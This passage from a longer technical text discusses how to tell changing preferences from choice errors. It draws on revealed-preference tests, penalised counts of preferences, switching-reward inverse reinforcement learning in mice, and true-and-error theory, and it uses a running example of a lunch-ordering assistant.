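Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, start from the opposite assumption, that people always buy what they like best at the time. They let the taste for one good, which they label good 1, vary from period to period:

u_t(q) = v(q) + α_t q¹

The superscript in q¹ labels the good and is not a power. The function v contains the person's base preferences, which never change. The *taste shifter* α_t is the extra utility that each unit of good 1 gives in period t, and it is negative if the person has gone off the good. Afriat's inequalities then become

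v_s − v_t + α_t(q¹_s − q¹_t) ≤ λ_t · p_t·(q_s − q_t)

together with α_t ≤ λ_t p¹_t, which stops base utility from falling as the person gets more of good 1. Setting every α_t to zero gives back the original test.

Dividing α_t by λ_t converts the shift from utility into pounds, and subtracting the result from the actual price gives the *virtual price*:

p̃¹_t = p¹_t − α_t/λ_t

At the virtual price, someone with the old tastes would buy exactly what the person with the new tastes buys at the actual price. When Ruth loses her taste for soup, her shopping changes just as it would if the price of soup rose.

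With soup as good 1 and Ruth's week 1 tastes as the base, if soup has a virtual price of p̃ in week 2, the noodle-heavy basket costs p̃ + 6 and the soup-heavy one costs 3p̃ + 2. The contradiction remains as long as she could have afforded the soup-heavy basket, which means 3p̃ + 2 ≤ p̃ + 6, or p̃ ≤ 2. Soup actually cost £1, so for the contradiction to disappear, her willingness to pay for a portion must have fallen by more than £1.

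We could just as well have let her taste for noodles vary. By the same calculation, the contradiction disappears if the virtual price of noodles in week 2 is below £1, compared with an actual price of £2. Either she likes soup less or she likes noodles more, and the purchases don't show which. The analyst has to choose in advance, on other grounds, which good her taste is allowed to vary for.

Many series of shifters will usually fit, so Adams and colleagues use a quadratic programme to find the series with the smallest sum of squares, Σ α_t², that satisfies the modified inequalities. They set α₁ to zero and fix v₁ and λ₁ at arbitrary constants, because utility has no natural zero or unit.

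The smallest shifter does not always give the lowest virtual price. With λ₁ = 1, Ruth's inequalities reduce to α₂ ≤ −1 − λ₂, so the shifter α₂ is closest to zero when λ₂, the value of a pound in week 2, is close to zero. But the virtual price is at least 2 + 1/λ₂, which is then very large. If we hold the value of a pound constant by setting λ₂ = 1 as well, the smallest shifter is −2 and the virtual price is £3. *Prices versus Preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2014), an earlier set of slides on the method, describes the virtual price from the programme as the lowest that the person could face. This is not true for Ruth, because the programme finds the least change in utility, which need not be the least change in willingness to pay.

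Their Theorem 2 raises a more basic difficulty. If the person buys a different quantity of good 1 in every period, some series of shifts in the taste for that one good will explain any purchases. The shifts can raise the virtual price of good 1 in every period until it dominates the cost of every basket. A basket with more of good 1 then always costs more than a basket with less, so the person could always have afforded the baskets with less of it than the one they chose, and never the ones with more. The revealed ranking therefore follows the quantity of good 1 and cannot contradict itself.

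Varian proved a closely related result in 1988. If the analyst does not observe the price of one good, utility maximisation rules out almost nothing, because the missing price could always have been high enough to remove the contradictions. Adams and colleagues do observe the price, but an unknown shift in taste still leaves the virtual price unknown.

This analysis would therefore treat someone who filled a basket by rolling dice as a shopper who makes no mistakes but whose tastes keep changing. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner led to the same conclusion about Ruth's lunches, but there the reward function could change in any way. Here, economists require tastes for every other good to stay fixed and the changing taste to enter the model in the simplest possible way, and the data still cannot refute the account. The fact that changing tastes can explain someone's purchases is therefore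 no evidence that their tastes changed. The data can test the account only when the person buys the same quantity of the good with the changing taste in more than one period. For instance, if somebody buys no tobacco in several periods, their purchases of everything else in those periods must satisfy GARP without the shifter.

### British smokers, 1980–2000

Adams and colleagues applied the method to tobacco, where there was good reason to expect tastes to change. They used the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year, and took every second year from 1980 to 2000. They skipped years to weaken the influence of habit, since the model treats each period separately. Over those years tobacco became much more expensive relative to other everyday goods.

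The survey drew a new sample each year, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead, they followed the generation aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and divided it into those who had left school by the minimum age of 15 and those who had stayed longer. In each group they ranked people by the share of their budget that went on tobacco and took the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles as light, moderate and heavy smokers, which gave six cohorts. To treat a percentile as if it were one person, they had to assume that changes in taste and price never alter people's rank within their education group.

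Large yearly rises in income also keep contradictions from showing up, because people could not have afforded their new baskets before. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each education group would buy with just enough money to afford its previous basket at the new prices. By these estimates, tobacco's share of the budget fell from 10.7% in 1980 to 9.4% in 2000 among heavy smokers with less education, and from about 7% to 2.5% among those with more education.

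Adams and colleagues ask how much of the fall in smoking was due to price and how much to taste. They do not give a percentage for either, but they conclude that the rise in price cannot explain the fall by itself in any of the six cohorts, and that a series of shifts in taste away from tobacco can account for the rest. The shifts were larger among the more educated, though the difference between education groups was statistically significant only for light and moderate smokers, not for heavy smokers. For heavy smokers with less education, the shift was indistinguishable from zero in several of the years. Adams and colleagues connect this with evidence that nicotine addiction is partly genetic, since genes would not have changed over the period.

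They then repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, because people may smoke more when they drink. Tastes changed very little among heavy smokers who also drank heavily, whatever their education. The evidence on education became less clear. In the detailed results, the gap between education levels was significant only among moderate smokers who drank little, but in the conclusion they claim a gap in every group except the heavy smokers who drank heavily.

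The study is better evidence that tastes for tobacco differed between groups than of how the fall in smoking divides between price and taste. If people smoke less when tobacco gets more expensive, this never contradicts a fixed utility function, however steep the fall. With two goods, and just enough money for the previous basket, a cohort violates GARP between one survey and the next only if it buys more tobacco after a relative price rise, or less after a price cut. The size of the fall therefore can't be what forces the taste shifts into the results. Some of the shifts probably come from purchases that moved the wrong way. Among light smokers with less education, the tobacco share rose from 4.8% to 6.8% between 1984 and 1986, though tobacco was not getting cheaper. (The confidence intervals for those two years overlap, so this may be sampling noise.) Other shifts come from the requirement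 that all six cohorts share the same base preferences v, with every shift measured from the tastes of one cohort in 1980. A light smoker's distance from that baseline therefore combines a difference between people with a change over time.

Much of what Adams and colleagues count as taste may also be belief. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who thought that smoking causes heart disease rose from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated and from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated. A smoker who cuts down after learning this has corrected a false belief, and may want health and cigarettes as much as before. Adams and colleagues think the pattern suggests a link between information and taste, but leave a formal test to later work. The distinction may not matter much to a government choosing between taxes and health campaigns because, as they point out, a successful campaign raises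 the virtual price of tobacco, like a "taste-tax". It matters more for judging whether smokers are better off, because a corrected belief, unlike a changed taste, suggests that their earlier smoking was a mistake.

### When the record or the price tag misleads

Ruth's contradiction may come from a data error, such as a wrong entry in the shopping record. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, developed a test that allows for such errors. In their model, each consumer's utility function stays fixed over time but can differ in any way from other consumers'. The true purchases satisfy the revealed preference inequalities, but the researcher observes them only with error.

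If errors can take any form, every data set passes the test, because one can always suppose that the true purchases were consistent and the records are wrong. Theorem 2 is the parallel result for unlimited changes of taste. To make it possible for data to fail the test, Aguiar and Kashaev assume that errors average out in some specified respect. For household surveys, they assume that people report their total spending correctly on average, even if they misreport particular items. For experiments, they assume that errors in quantities or in prices average zero. They then test whether any pattern of errors that meets this condition could reconcile the whole population's recorded purchases with fixed preferences.

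Using a panel of Spanish households, Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject a model of fixed preferences with a constant discount factor for people living alone. An earlier test that made no allowance for error had rejected that model on the same data. Aguiar and Kashaev did reject it for couples, and they suggest that the inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences. If one partner gains more say over the shopping, the household's purchases change even though neither partner wants anything different, and this can be mistaken for a change of taste.

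Their second application was a laboratory experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which most participants fail the standard test. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject fixed preferences when they assumed that participants misperceived prices, with errors averaging zero. They strongly rejected them when they assumed instead that participants slipped while entering their choices, again with errors averaging zero. The result therefore depends on where in the process the errors occur. A misread price is a false belief, like the one about the peanuts, while a faulty entry in a survey is not an error by the shopper.

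A misread price can explain inconsistent purchases just as a changed taste can. If Ruth thought soup cost more than £2 in week 2, when it really cost £1, her purchases no longer contradict each other. This threshold is the same as before because a misperceived price enters the inequalities exactly where the virtual price does. A shopper who misreads the label by some amount therefore buys the same things as one whose willingness to pay has changed by that amount.

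The requirement that errors average zero separates the two accounts. If a whole population stops liking tobacco, the apparent misperceptions all point the same way, and a test with enough data could reject error as the explanation. But if some people come to like soup more while others come to like it less, the shifts can cancel out and the test would accept them as misread prices, so passing it does not show that tastes were stable. The requirement also concerns an average over many people, so it cannot settle whether Ruth misread the label or stopped liking soup.

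## Charging a price for each extra preference or switch

Dembo attributes every contradiction in a record to error, while Adams and colleagues attribute every one to taste. Real records probably contain both, so an analyst has to decide how many contradictory choices justify a second preference. One approach is to set a penalty for each preference and add one only if it explains enough choices to outweigh the penalty.

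### How many preferences does Ruth have?

Suppose Ruth has ordered lunch 100 times from the same five dishes. She chose soup 70 times, noodles 24 times, salad three times, pie twice and curry once. One ranking with soup at the top explains 70 of these orders, and the Houtman–Maks approach would count the other 30 as errors. In 2002 Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed treating no choices as errors and finding the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Ruth's orders require five rankings, because each dish she ordered has to be at the top of one.

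Five would be a sensible answer if Ruth never made mistakes. But if she ordered the curry by accident, that order added a preference to the count. A longer record makes the problem worse, because even a tiny error rate will eventually produce every possible mistake.

Liang illustrates both extremes with diners who choose among ten main dishes. When frog legs are on the menu, the diners infer that the chef is good and prefer dishes that are hard to cook. Otherwise they prefer easy ones. Their choices follow these two rankings with a little logit noise. The best single ranking leaves 53% of the choices unexplained, two rankings leave 7%, and adding a third only reduces this to 4%. Under the Houtman–Maks approach, more than half of the choices would count as errors, while the method of Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler would yield six preferences.

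Liang's own method lies between these two. Let ε(k) be the number of choices that the best k rankings leave unexplained. The analyst picks the k that minimises

k + λ·ε(k)

Here λ is the penalty for an unexplained choice divided by the penalty for a preference, so adding another ranking is worthwhile only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. Since Ruth's menu never varies, k rankings can explain at most her choices of her k most frequent dishes, which makes ε(k) easy to calculate.

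| Number of preferences k | Unexplained lunches ε(k) | k + λ·ε(k) at λ = 1/40 | At λ = 1/8 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 61 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.15 | 2.75 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.03 | 4.13 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a price of eight lunches per preference (λ = 1/8), the smallest total is 2.75, which gives Ruth two preferences. A price of 40 lunches gives her one, and a price of half a lunch gives her five. Any λ below 1/ε(1) gives the Houtman–Maks answer, and any λ above 1 gives that of Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler. Ruth has two preferences at any price between three and 24 lunches, which is some reassurance that the answer does not depend on a lucky choice of λ.

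### When the count is right

Liang's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the method finds the true number of preferences, K. Suppose that the error rate is at most e on every menu, and write s = 1/(λn) for the price as a share of the n choices in the record. If

e < s < d·(1−e)^K

then the probability that the method returns K approaches 1 as the record grows.

d measures how clearly the preferences differ. K choices form a group if each picks a different dish and all K of those dishes were available every time. No single ranking can explain two choices in a group, so the group needs K rankings. In a long record without errors, d is the number of groups that share no choices, divided by the total number of choices. Each group contains K choices, so d is at most 1/K.

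The first inequality keeps out false preferences. Errors make up a smaller share of the record than the price s, so a ranking that explains only errors is never worth adding. The second inequality protects the real preferences. A group survives intact only if all K of its choices are free of error, which happens with probability at least (1−e)^K. Omitting a real preference then leaves about one choice unexplained in each surviving group. In Ruth's record, each bowl of noodles can be paired with a bowl of soup, so d is about 0.24. If her error rate is 6%, the price must be between 6% and about 21% of the record, so a price of eight lunches in 100 works.

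The conditions are strict when there are many preferences. Even if the preferences differ as clearly as possible, so that d = 1/K, a price can satisfy both inequalities only if the error rate is below about 27% for two preferences, 11% for five and 6% for ten.

The count can be badly wrong outside these conditions. Suppose somebody has no preferences and rolls dice to choose among soup, noodles and salad. Each menu offers two or all three of the dishes, and every such menu is equally common. The best single ranking leaves about 54% of the choices unexplained. Two opposite rankings explain every choice from a two-dish menu and two-thirds of those from the full menu, leaving only about 8% unexplained. Any price between about 8% and 46% of the record therefore gives a count of two preferences for this person.

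Even if we know how many preferences a person has, we may not be able to tell what they are. Under Liang's Proposition 1, choices never determine a set of three or more rankings, even when the person makes no errors. They can determine a pair only if the favourite in each ranking comes last in the other. Suppose Ruth ranks soup, noodles, salad on ordinary days and noodles, soup, salad after swimming. Moving soup to the bottom of the second ranking gives noodles, salad, soup. The new pair explains every choice that the old pair explains, because the ordinary ranking still accounts for any choice of soup. An assistant that adopted the new pair would give Ruth a salad after swimming if the noodles had sold out, although she would rather have soup.

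This happens because the method adds the same penalty for every ranking, however many different choices the ranking could explain. Liang suggests penalizing each distinct choice that the rankings allow instead. Under suitable conditions, this recovers which dishes Ruth might deliberately choose from each menu, but still not which ranking goes with which day. To recover the rankings, the analyst needs to record the circumstances, such as whether Ruth has been swimming, and assign one ranking to each. Liang proves that this works if every real combination of menu, circumstance and choice is common enough. With a 6% error rate, her condition requires each combination to make up about 13% of the record, so it suits a few menus better than a long and varied history.

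These results seem to rely on the kind of simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann found insufficient for separating a planner from a reward function. But Liang assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, which fixes most of the choice rule in advance. The penalty is then needed only to determine how many preferences they have.

### Five hundred Danish households

Crawford and Pendakur (2012) used the method of Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler to study how 500 Danish households bought six kinds of milk. They had one month of quantities and prices for each household. No single utility function could explain more than about two-thirds of the households, but five could explain all of them. Liang reanalysed these results and found that the fifth preference type accounts for only eight of the 500 observations.

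Liang suggests setting the penalty for each extra preference slightly above the error rate the analyst thinks plausible. At an error rate of 5%, a preference has to explain 25 households. The third preference explains 53 households that the first two do not, but the fourth explains only 18 more, so the analyst should stop at three. The table gives the results for other error rates.

| Preferences | Households left unexplained | Assumed error rate that leads to this answer |
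|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | below 1.6% |

(The unexplained counts come from an approximate search, so the true ones may be slightly lower.)

It's hard to believe that fewer than 1.6% of the households made a mistake or appear wrongly in the data, so the argument against a fifth preference is strong. The argument for three preferences rather than two is weaker, because either number would be possible if the households erred about as often as the middle half of Dembo's laboratory participants. As with the two sessions of lunches, the conclusion about preferences depends on the error rate the analyst supplies.

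The milk data also concern differences between households rather than changes within one. Liang's method also applies to a single person, but the extra preferences it finds may not be changes of taste. Ruth's second preference might come from her swimming days or from a colleague who sometimes orders on her account.

### Charging for switches over time

Liang's count, like Dembo's, does not use the dates of the choices. An analyst can take the dates into account by adding a penalty for each switch between preferences. If Ruth's 24 bowls of noodles are her last 24 lunches, one switch explains them, but if they are scattered through the record, explaining them might require 48 switches, one before and one after each bowl.

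Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to IRL. They let the reward function r_t differ at every time step t, and look for the rewards that

minimise the number of steps at which r_{t+1} ≠ r_t, subject to the rewards producing exactly the observed policy

Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It extends the current interval for as long as some fixed reward function can explain all the behaviour in it. When no fixed function can, it marks a switch and starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest number of switches in reasonable computing time. Behaviour can still change within an interval, because even someone with fixed tastes acts differently as a deadline approaches.

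They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that moved around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps, with five switches at random times. It found all five when they supplied the agent's exact policy, and also when they estimated the policy from eight million recorded runs and allowed for sampling error. With a million runs it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. It never overestimated the number of switches, so with too little data it misses real changes rather than reporting false ones. Needing so much data is still a serious limitation, because the estimates require many runs in which the switches happen at the same moments, and Ruth has only one history of lunches.

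Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that may change at every step but are always mixtures of a few shared features. They put the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and aim to minimise its rank, which is the number of features needed. Rank is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) instead. In a simulation where the agent's reward came from varying mixtures of a "home" feature and a "water" feature, the method recovered both features. The recovered rewards also transferred well to a grid with added barriers, where they predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did, with an average log-likelihood of −1.252 compared with −1.250 (closer to zero is better).

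Both methods fix the rationality parameter β at 1, so neither lets the noise level vary separately from the rewards. Only the product of β and the reward affects choices, so an agent that becomes careless behaves exactly like one whose rewards have all shrunk by the same factor. The first method would count this change as a switch, while the second would fit it using the same features with smaller weights.

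### Drifting mice and switching mice

Tastes may also drift gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model an animal's reward in place s at time t as

r_t(s) = Σ_k w_{k,t} · g_k(s)

Each g_k is a "goal map", which gives every place a fixed value, and w_{k,t} is the weight the animal puts on that map at time t. The fitting procedure alternates between the maps and the weights to maximise

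Σ log π_t(a_t|s_t) − η Σ g_k(s)² − (1/2σ²) Σ (w_{k,t} − w_{k,t−1})²

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the animal's actions, the second penalizes extreme maps, and the third penalizes changes in the weights. Because the third penalty depends on the square of each change, a single jump of 1 adds ten times the total penalty of ten steps of 0.1. The model therefore tends to represent a sudden change of mind as a gradual one.

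Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to data from mice that had explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, it produced one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at the entrance, which led home. The water port was worth most at first, but after about six seconds the entrance was worth more. The model predicted held-out journeys much better than models with a fixed reward. However, the researchers first used a clustering algorithm to pick about 200 journeys that followed a similar course. The time pattern is an average across those journeys, so it does not show when a particular mouse changed its mind.

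It is also doubtful that these mice changed their preferences in the sense used here. A mouse that goes home after drinking may have the same utility function as before, one in which water is worth more when the mouse is thirsty. The port also dispensed water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that was still thirsty had little reason to wait beside it.

The model has no separate noise parameter, so noise can vary only through the size of the weights. If all the weights shrink together, the mouse may care less about everything or may be choosing more carelessly. A change in their relative size is better evidence of a change in goals. With only two options, there are no relative weights to compare. If Ruth's chance of choosing soup falls from 90% to 60%, either her liking for soup or her β may have fallen. If it falls to 30%, noise alone can't be the reason, because lowering β never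 takes the chance of choosing the preferred dish below 50%.

Later models replace the drift with jumps between a few fixed reward functions, often called intentions. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* after evidence emerged that mice alternate between discrete strategies. In their model, the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) also take the animal's recent history into account in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*.

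Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise the whole history and give each intention k a weight f_k(i) at each step i. They combine this weight with how well the intention explains the action, so the probability that intention k was active is

w_{i,k} ∝ f_k(i) · π_k(a_i|s_i)

They then fit each reward function to the actions, weighted by these probabilities, and train the network to minimise

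−Σ w_{i,k} log f_k(i) + η₁ Σ w_{i,k} |f_k(i) − f_k(i−1)| + η₂ Σ KL(f(i−1) ‖ f(i))

The last two terms penalise switching. The first of them penalises abrupt changes in the weights, and the second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Sheng and colleagues set η₁ = 2.22 and η₂ = 1.48 for the mice, and set both to zero in their other experiments.

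With three intentions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring, they report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 on the labyrinth data, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. The fit does not determine how many intentions there are, because it kept improving with each one they added, from −0.76 with two to −0.52 with six. They chose three partly because the task has two obvious goals, and they report that extra intentions split the behaviour into fragments that nobody can name. The network also receives the current action when it assigns the intention, which may inflate the scores of the larger models, since with more intentions it is easier to pick one that fits an action already known.

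The choice rule again has a fixed β, but the scale of each intention's reward function can make choices more or less noisy. This matters for the third intention, "exploring", in which the mice had no dominant destination and the model's predictions were less certain. The mice may have been curious, but a period of careless wandering with no change of goal could look very similar.

### Repeated mistakes and short-lived tastes

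People often repeat the same mistake. Theorem 1 allows for this, because it only limits how often errors occur. Even if all of Ruth's errors were orders of curry, they wouldn't count as a preference as long as their share of the record was below the price.

The analyst has to set the price without observing the error rate. Suppose the lunch app sometimes lists curry first, and Ruth taps it without looking on ten days out of 100. At a price of eight lunches per preference, she appears to like curry, and the assistant will order it for her. A price of 12 lunches would prevent this, but the analyst would have a reason to choose it only after suspecting that the curries were mistakes. If a default option misleads her more than half the time on some menu, no price satisfies the theorem.

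Short-lived tastes cause the opposite problem. Suppose Ruth's three salads were on consecutive Tuesdays, during a few weeks when she really did prefer salad. With a penalty of eight lunches per preference, the method classifies them as errors. A penalty below three would let the method count them as a preference, but it would also count any mistake that Ruth makes three times as a preference.

The dates of Ruth's orders help distinguish a craving from accidents, up to a point. If she orders salad by accident 2% of the time and her accidents are independent, the chance of three accidental salads in a row somewhere in 100 lunches is less than one in a thousand. A model that uses the order of the lunches could therefore detect a craving that Liang's count misses, provided that it doesn't penalize the switches to salad and back too heavily. But accidents can also come in runs. If an app update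 put the salad button where the soup button used to be, and the developers took three weeks to fix it, the record could look the same as if Ruth had craved salad. To judge which explanation is more likely, the assistant would need to know how often Ruth slips when her tastes have had no time to change.

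## Asking the same question twice in one session

Asking people the same question twice in quick succession is one way to find out how often they answer by mistake. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues built *true-and-error theory* on this idea, mostly to study choices between gambles. They assume that a person has one set of true preferences at any given time and that each answer may misreport them by accident. If someone answers the same question differently within one short session, one of the answers must be an error.

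Suppose the assistant asks its users "soup or noodles?" twice in each session, with many other questions in between, and 10% of them contradict themselves. Within a session only errors cause reversals, so k = 2e(1−e) = 0.10 and e ≈ 0.053. If 18% of answers reverse between sessions, as before, the reversal-rate equation r = (1−c)k + c(1−k) has only one unknown left:

c = (r − k) / (1 − 2k) = (0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

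The replicates therefore single out one of the three populations that could have produced the 18%, the one in which one person in ten changed preference. The change probability is larger than the eight-point difference between the two rates because an error sometimes hides a change. (With only 100 users, a difference of eight points would be borderline evidence that anybody's preference had changed.)

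Asking the question twice in a session also helps to judge whether Ruth's own preference changed. If she chose soup once and noodles once a session later, the chance that it changed is 50%. If she chose soup twice in the first session and noodles twice in the second, the chance rises to about 95%, assuming that the two dishes are equally popular. If she chose each dish once in the second session, those two answers cancel out and the chance is 10%, the same as for anyone.

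Under noisy rationality, the error rate instead depends on how much better one option is than the other. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives a counterexample. Someone who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. They will always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but they will still choose Paris over Rome plus a dollar about half the time. The dollar decides one comparison and hardly affects the other, which could not happen if choices depended only on differences in utility. True-and-error theory therefore allows each choice problem to have its own error rate and uses the repeated questions to measure it.

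### What choice proportions hide

Suppose Ruth chooses noodles 60% of the time. The two accounts below both produce that proportion. Their numbers come from *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013).

| Ruth on this account | Soup twice | Soup, then noodles | Noodles, then soup | Noodles twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers noodles, errs 40% of the time | 16% | 24% | 24% | 36% |
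| Prefers noodles in 63% of sessions, errs 11% of the time | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

On the first account, the assistant should order noodles every week. On the second, it should find out which preference she has today. The proportion of noodles can't settle which account is right, but the pairs of answers can. If p is the share of sessions in which she truly prefers noodles, then

P(noodles twice) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

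P(soup twice) = (1−p)(1−e)² + pe²

P(soup, then noodles) = P(noodles, then soup) = e(1−e)

The four frequencies add up to 1, so there are three independent numbers and only two unknowns. This leaves one way to test the model, which is to check whether the two kinds of reversal are equally common. If 32% of the pairs were soup then noodles and only 12% were noodles then soup, the model would be wrong.

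With three options, choice proportions can also hide whether someone's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers soup to noodles and noodles to salad, she also prefers soup to salad. Suppose the assistant offers three users every pair of these dishes, and each user chooses soup over noodles two-thirds of the time, noodles over salad two-thirds of the time, and soup over salad two-thirds of the time. The first user always ranks the dishes soup, noodles, salad, but errs on a third of her answers. The second makes no errors, but has that ranking in two-thirds of the sessions and the reverse ranking in the rest. The third also makes no errors, and has the first user's ranking in a third of the sessions. In another third he prefers soup to noodles, noodles to salad and salad to soup, and in the remaining third he has the opposite of each of these preferences.

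To tell these people apart, we need to look at whole patterns of answers. Three questions have eight possible patterns, two of them circular, so asking each question twice gives 64 possible combinations. The model has three error rates and eight probabilities for the true patterns, which must sum to 1. This leaves 53 degrees of freedom to test it. The first user repeats all three answers within a session only about 17% of the time, while the other two always do. We can identify the third because he repeats circular patterns.

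Birnbaum and Wan tested this on simulated data. Five of their data sets had almost the same choice proportions, although they came from very different processes. In the four generated from true preferences plus error, the analysis recovered the 10% error rate and estimated the frequency of each true pattern to within about two percentage points. In the fifth, they had drawn every answer independently at random, and the analysis returned a single fixed ranking with an error rate of about 35%. As they acknowledge, a person who adopts a new ranking before every answer could produce the same data. Repeating a question can therefore separate errors from slow changes of preference, but not from changes between one question and the next.

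### Individuals, groups and drifting tastes

Researchers can apply the same equations to one person over many sessions, where p is the share of sessions in which that person prefers noodles, or to many people in a single session, where p is the share of people who prefer noodles. A group study with one session can measure errors and differences between people, but not changes in preference, because nobody answers in a second session. Its simplest form assumes that everyone has the same error rate.

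The individual version gives the frequency of each preference but not the order in which preferences follow one another. Birnbaum and Wan add this with a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to a new preference depends only on the current one. They suppose that some parameter of the person's decision-making drifts from session to session. Birnbaum later wrote out a simple version:

θ(t+1) = w·θ(t) + (1−w)·(a random draw)

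If w = 1, the parameter θ never moves, and if w = 0, the person starts afresh in every session. In one of Birnbaum and Wan's examples, A is a 50% chance of $100, B a 58% chance of $92 and C a 66% chance of $84. As θ rises, the ranking changes from A, B, C to B, A, C, then B, C, A and finally C, B, A. Only neighbouring rankings can follow each other, so nobody switches from favouring A to favouring C in a single step.

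In the case of two dishes, suppose that Ruth's preference flips with probability c between each session and the next. The reversal rate between answers n sessions apart is then

r_n = ½ · [1 − (1−2c)ⁿ · (1−2e)²]

In the running example, the two answers differ 10% of the time within a session, 18% between neighbouring sessions, 24% between sessions two apart and 30% between sessions three apart. If the person's taste were fixed, the rate would stay at 10%.

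### Students choosing between gambles

In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) tested 102 students in two sessions a week apart. Each student worked through the same choice problems in many blocks, and they treated reversals within a block as errors. In some problems one gamble *dominated* the other, meaning that it gave at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. For example, students could draw from 100 tickets of which 90 paid $96, five paid $14 and five paid $12, or from 100 tickets of which 85 paid $96, five paid $90 and ten paid $12. The first set dominates the second.

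Two invented students in the paper show why raw counts mislead. Jane and Joe each face two such problems in 20 blocks. Jane picks the worse gamble in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30%. But Jane contradicts herself in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, she would pick the worse gamble both times in about 2.3 blocks on average even if she never preferred it, and she does so in two. Joe contradicts himself in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 11%. At that rate, errors alone would lead him to pick the worse gamble both times in 0.25 blocks on average, but he does so in four. Joe therefore seems to have preferred the worse gamble in about a quarter of his blocks, while errors alone could explain Jane's choices.

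Among the real students, the median error rate was 17%. Birnbaum and Bahra estimated that 86 of the 102 truly preferred the dominated gamble at least some of the time, and that 39 of them always did. The model fitted seven students badly. One of these chose the worse gamble 20 times out of 21 in one problem and only three times in the other. The two problems were similar but not identical, so this student may have recognized the better gamble in only one of them. If so, the problems were not true repeats of the same question.

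Repeating a question only exposes errors that come and go. Under the theory, somebody who misjudges the tickets in the same way every time has a true preference for the worse gamble. The theory therefore makes the normative assumption that only unsystematic departures count as mistakes. Yet it is natural to describe most of these 86 people as mistaken, and in the second study the experimenters even had participants reread the instructions if they chose a dominated gamble in the practice trials without noticing.

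Birnbaum's 2021 study is a more direct test of whether preferences change. Twenty-four students chose between gambles online in 30 sessions in April 2020. Each session showed 12 problems twice, in random order and with the positions of the gambles swapped, and included two checks for careless answers. Birnbaum left out two students who answered more or less at random. The remaining 22 reversed 13.5% of their answers within sessions and 18.1% between sessions. For 21 of the 22, reversals became more frequent as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was statistically significant for 15. Four of the other seven seemed to have one fixed pattern of preferences throughout.

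Putting these averages into the formula for c gives an error rate of about 7% and a change probability of about 6% for a typical pair of sessions. About 30% of the reversals between sessions would then involve a true change. This is a rough calculation because it treats all students and problems as alike. The median correlation of 0.79 between gap and reversals measures how regular the trend is, not how large, because it uses the average number of reversals at each gap, which smooths out most of the noise.

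The students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, or about four minutes each, so it is doubtful that their attitudes to money really changed during a session. One student gave contradictory answers in each of the first 21 sessions, then changed to a new pattern and was perfectly consistent in the last eight. The new pattern was circular, and would result from always taking the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize. A tired student might well adopt this as a shortcut. Birnbaum and Wan count a new decision rule as a true change of preference, but in the terms used here the choice rule may have changed while the utility function stayed the same. The estimate of c includes changes in either one.

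Two other students were 99% consistent but chose the dominated gamble in every check. In one check, every colour of marble paid more under the gamble they rejected. They seem to have picked the gamble with the smaller range of prizes each time. Their error rate was close to zero, although it's hard to believe they wanted less money.

### The dispute over independence

The theory grew partly out of an argument about how to test transitivity. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed a test that uses only choice proportions. If a person's preferences are a mixture of transitive rankings and they make no errors, the chances of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must add up to between 1 and 2. In their statistical analysis, they assumed that answers are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that the odds of each answer to a question stay the same every time it is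 asked, whatever the person answered before. They put other questions between repetitions to make this assumption more plausible.

Birnbaum objected that people with circular preferences might pass this test, as the third diner would, and that people with orderly preferences might fail it. For example, someone who always ranks the gambles X, Y, Z but errs 10%, 10% and 30% of the time on the three choices would fail with a total of 2.1.

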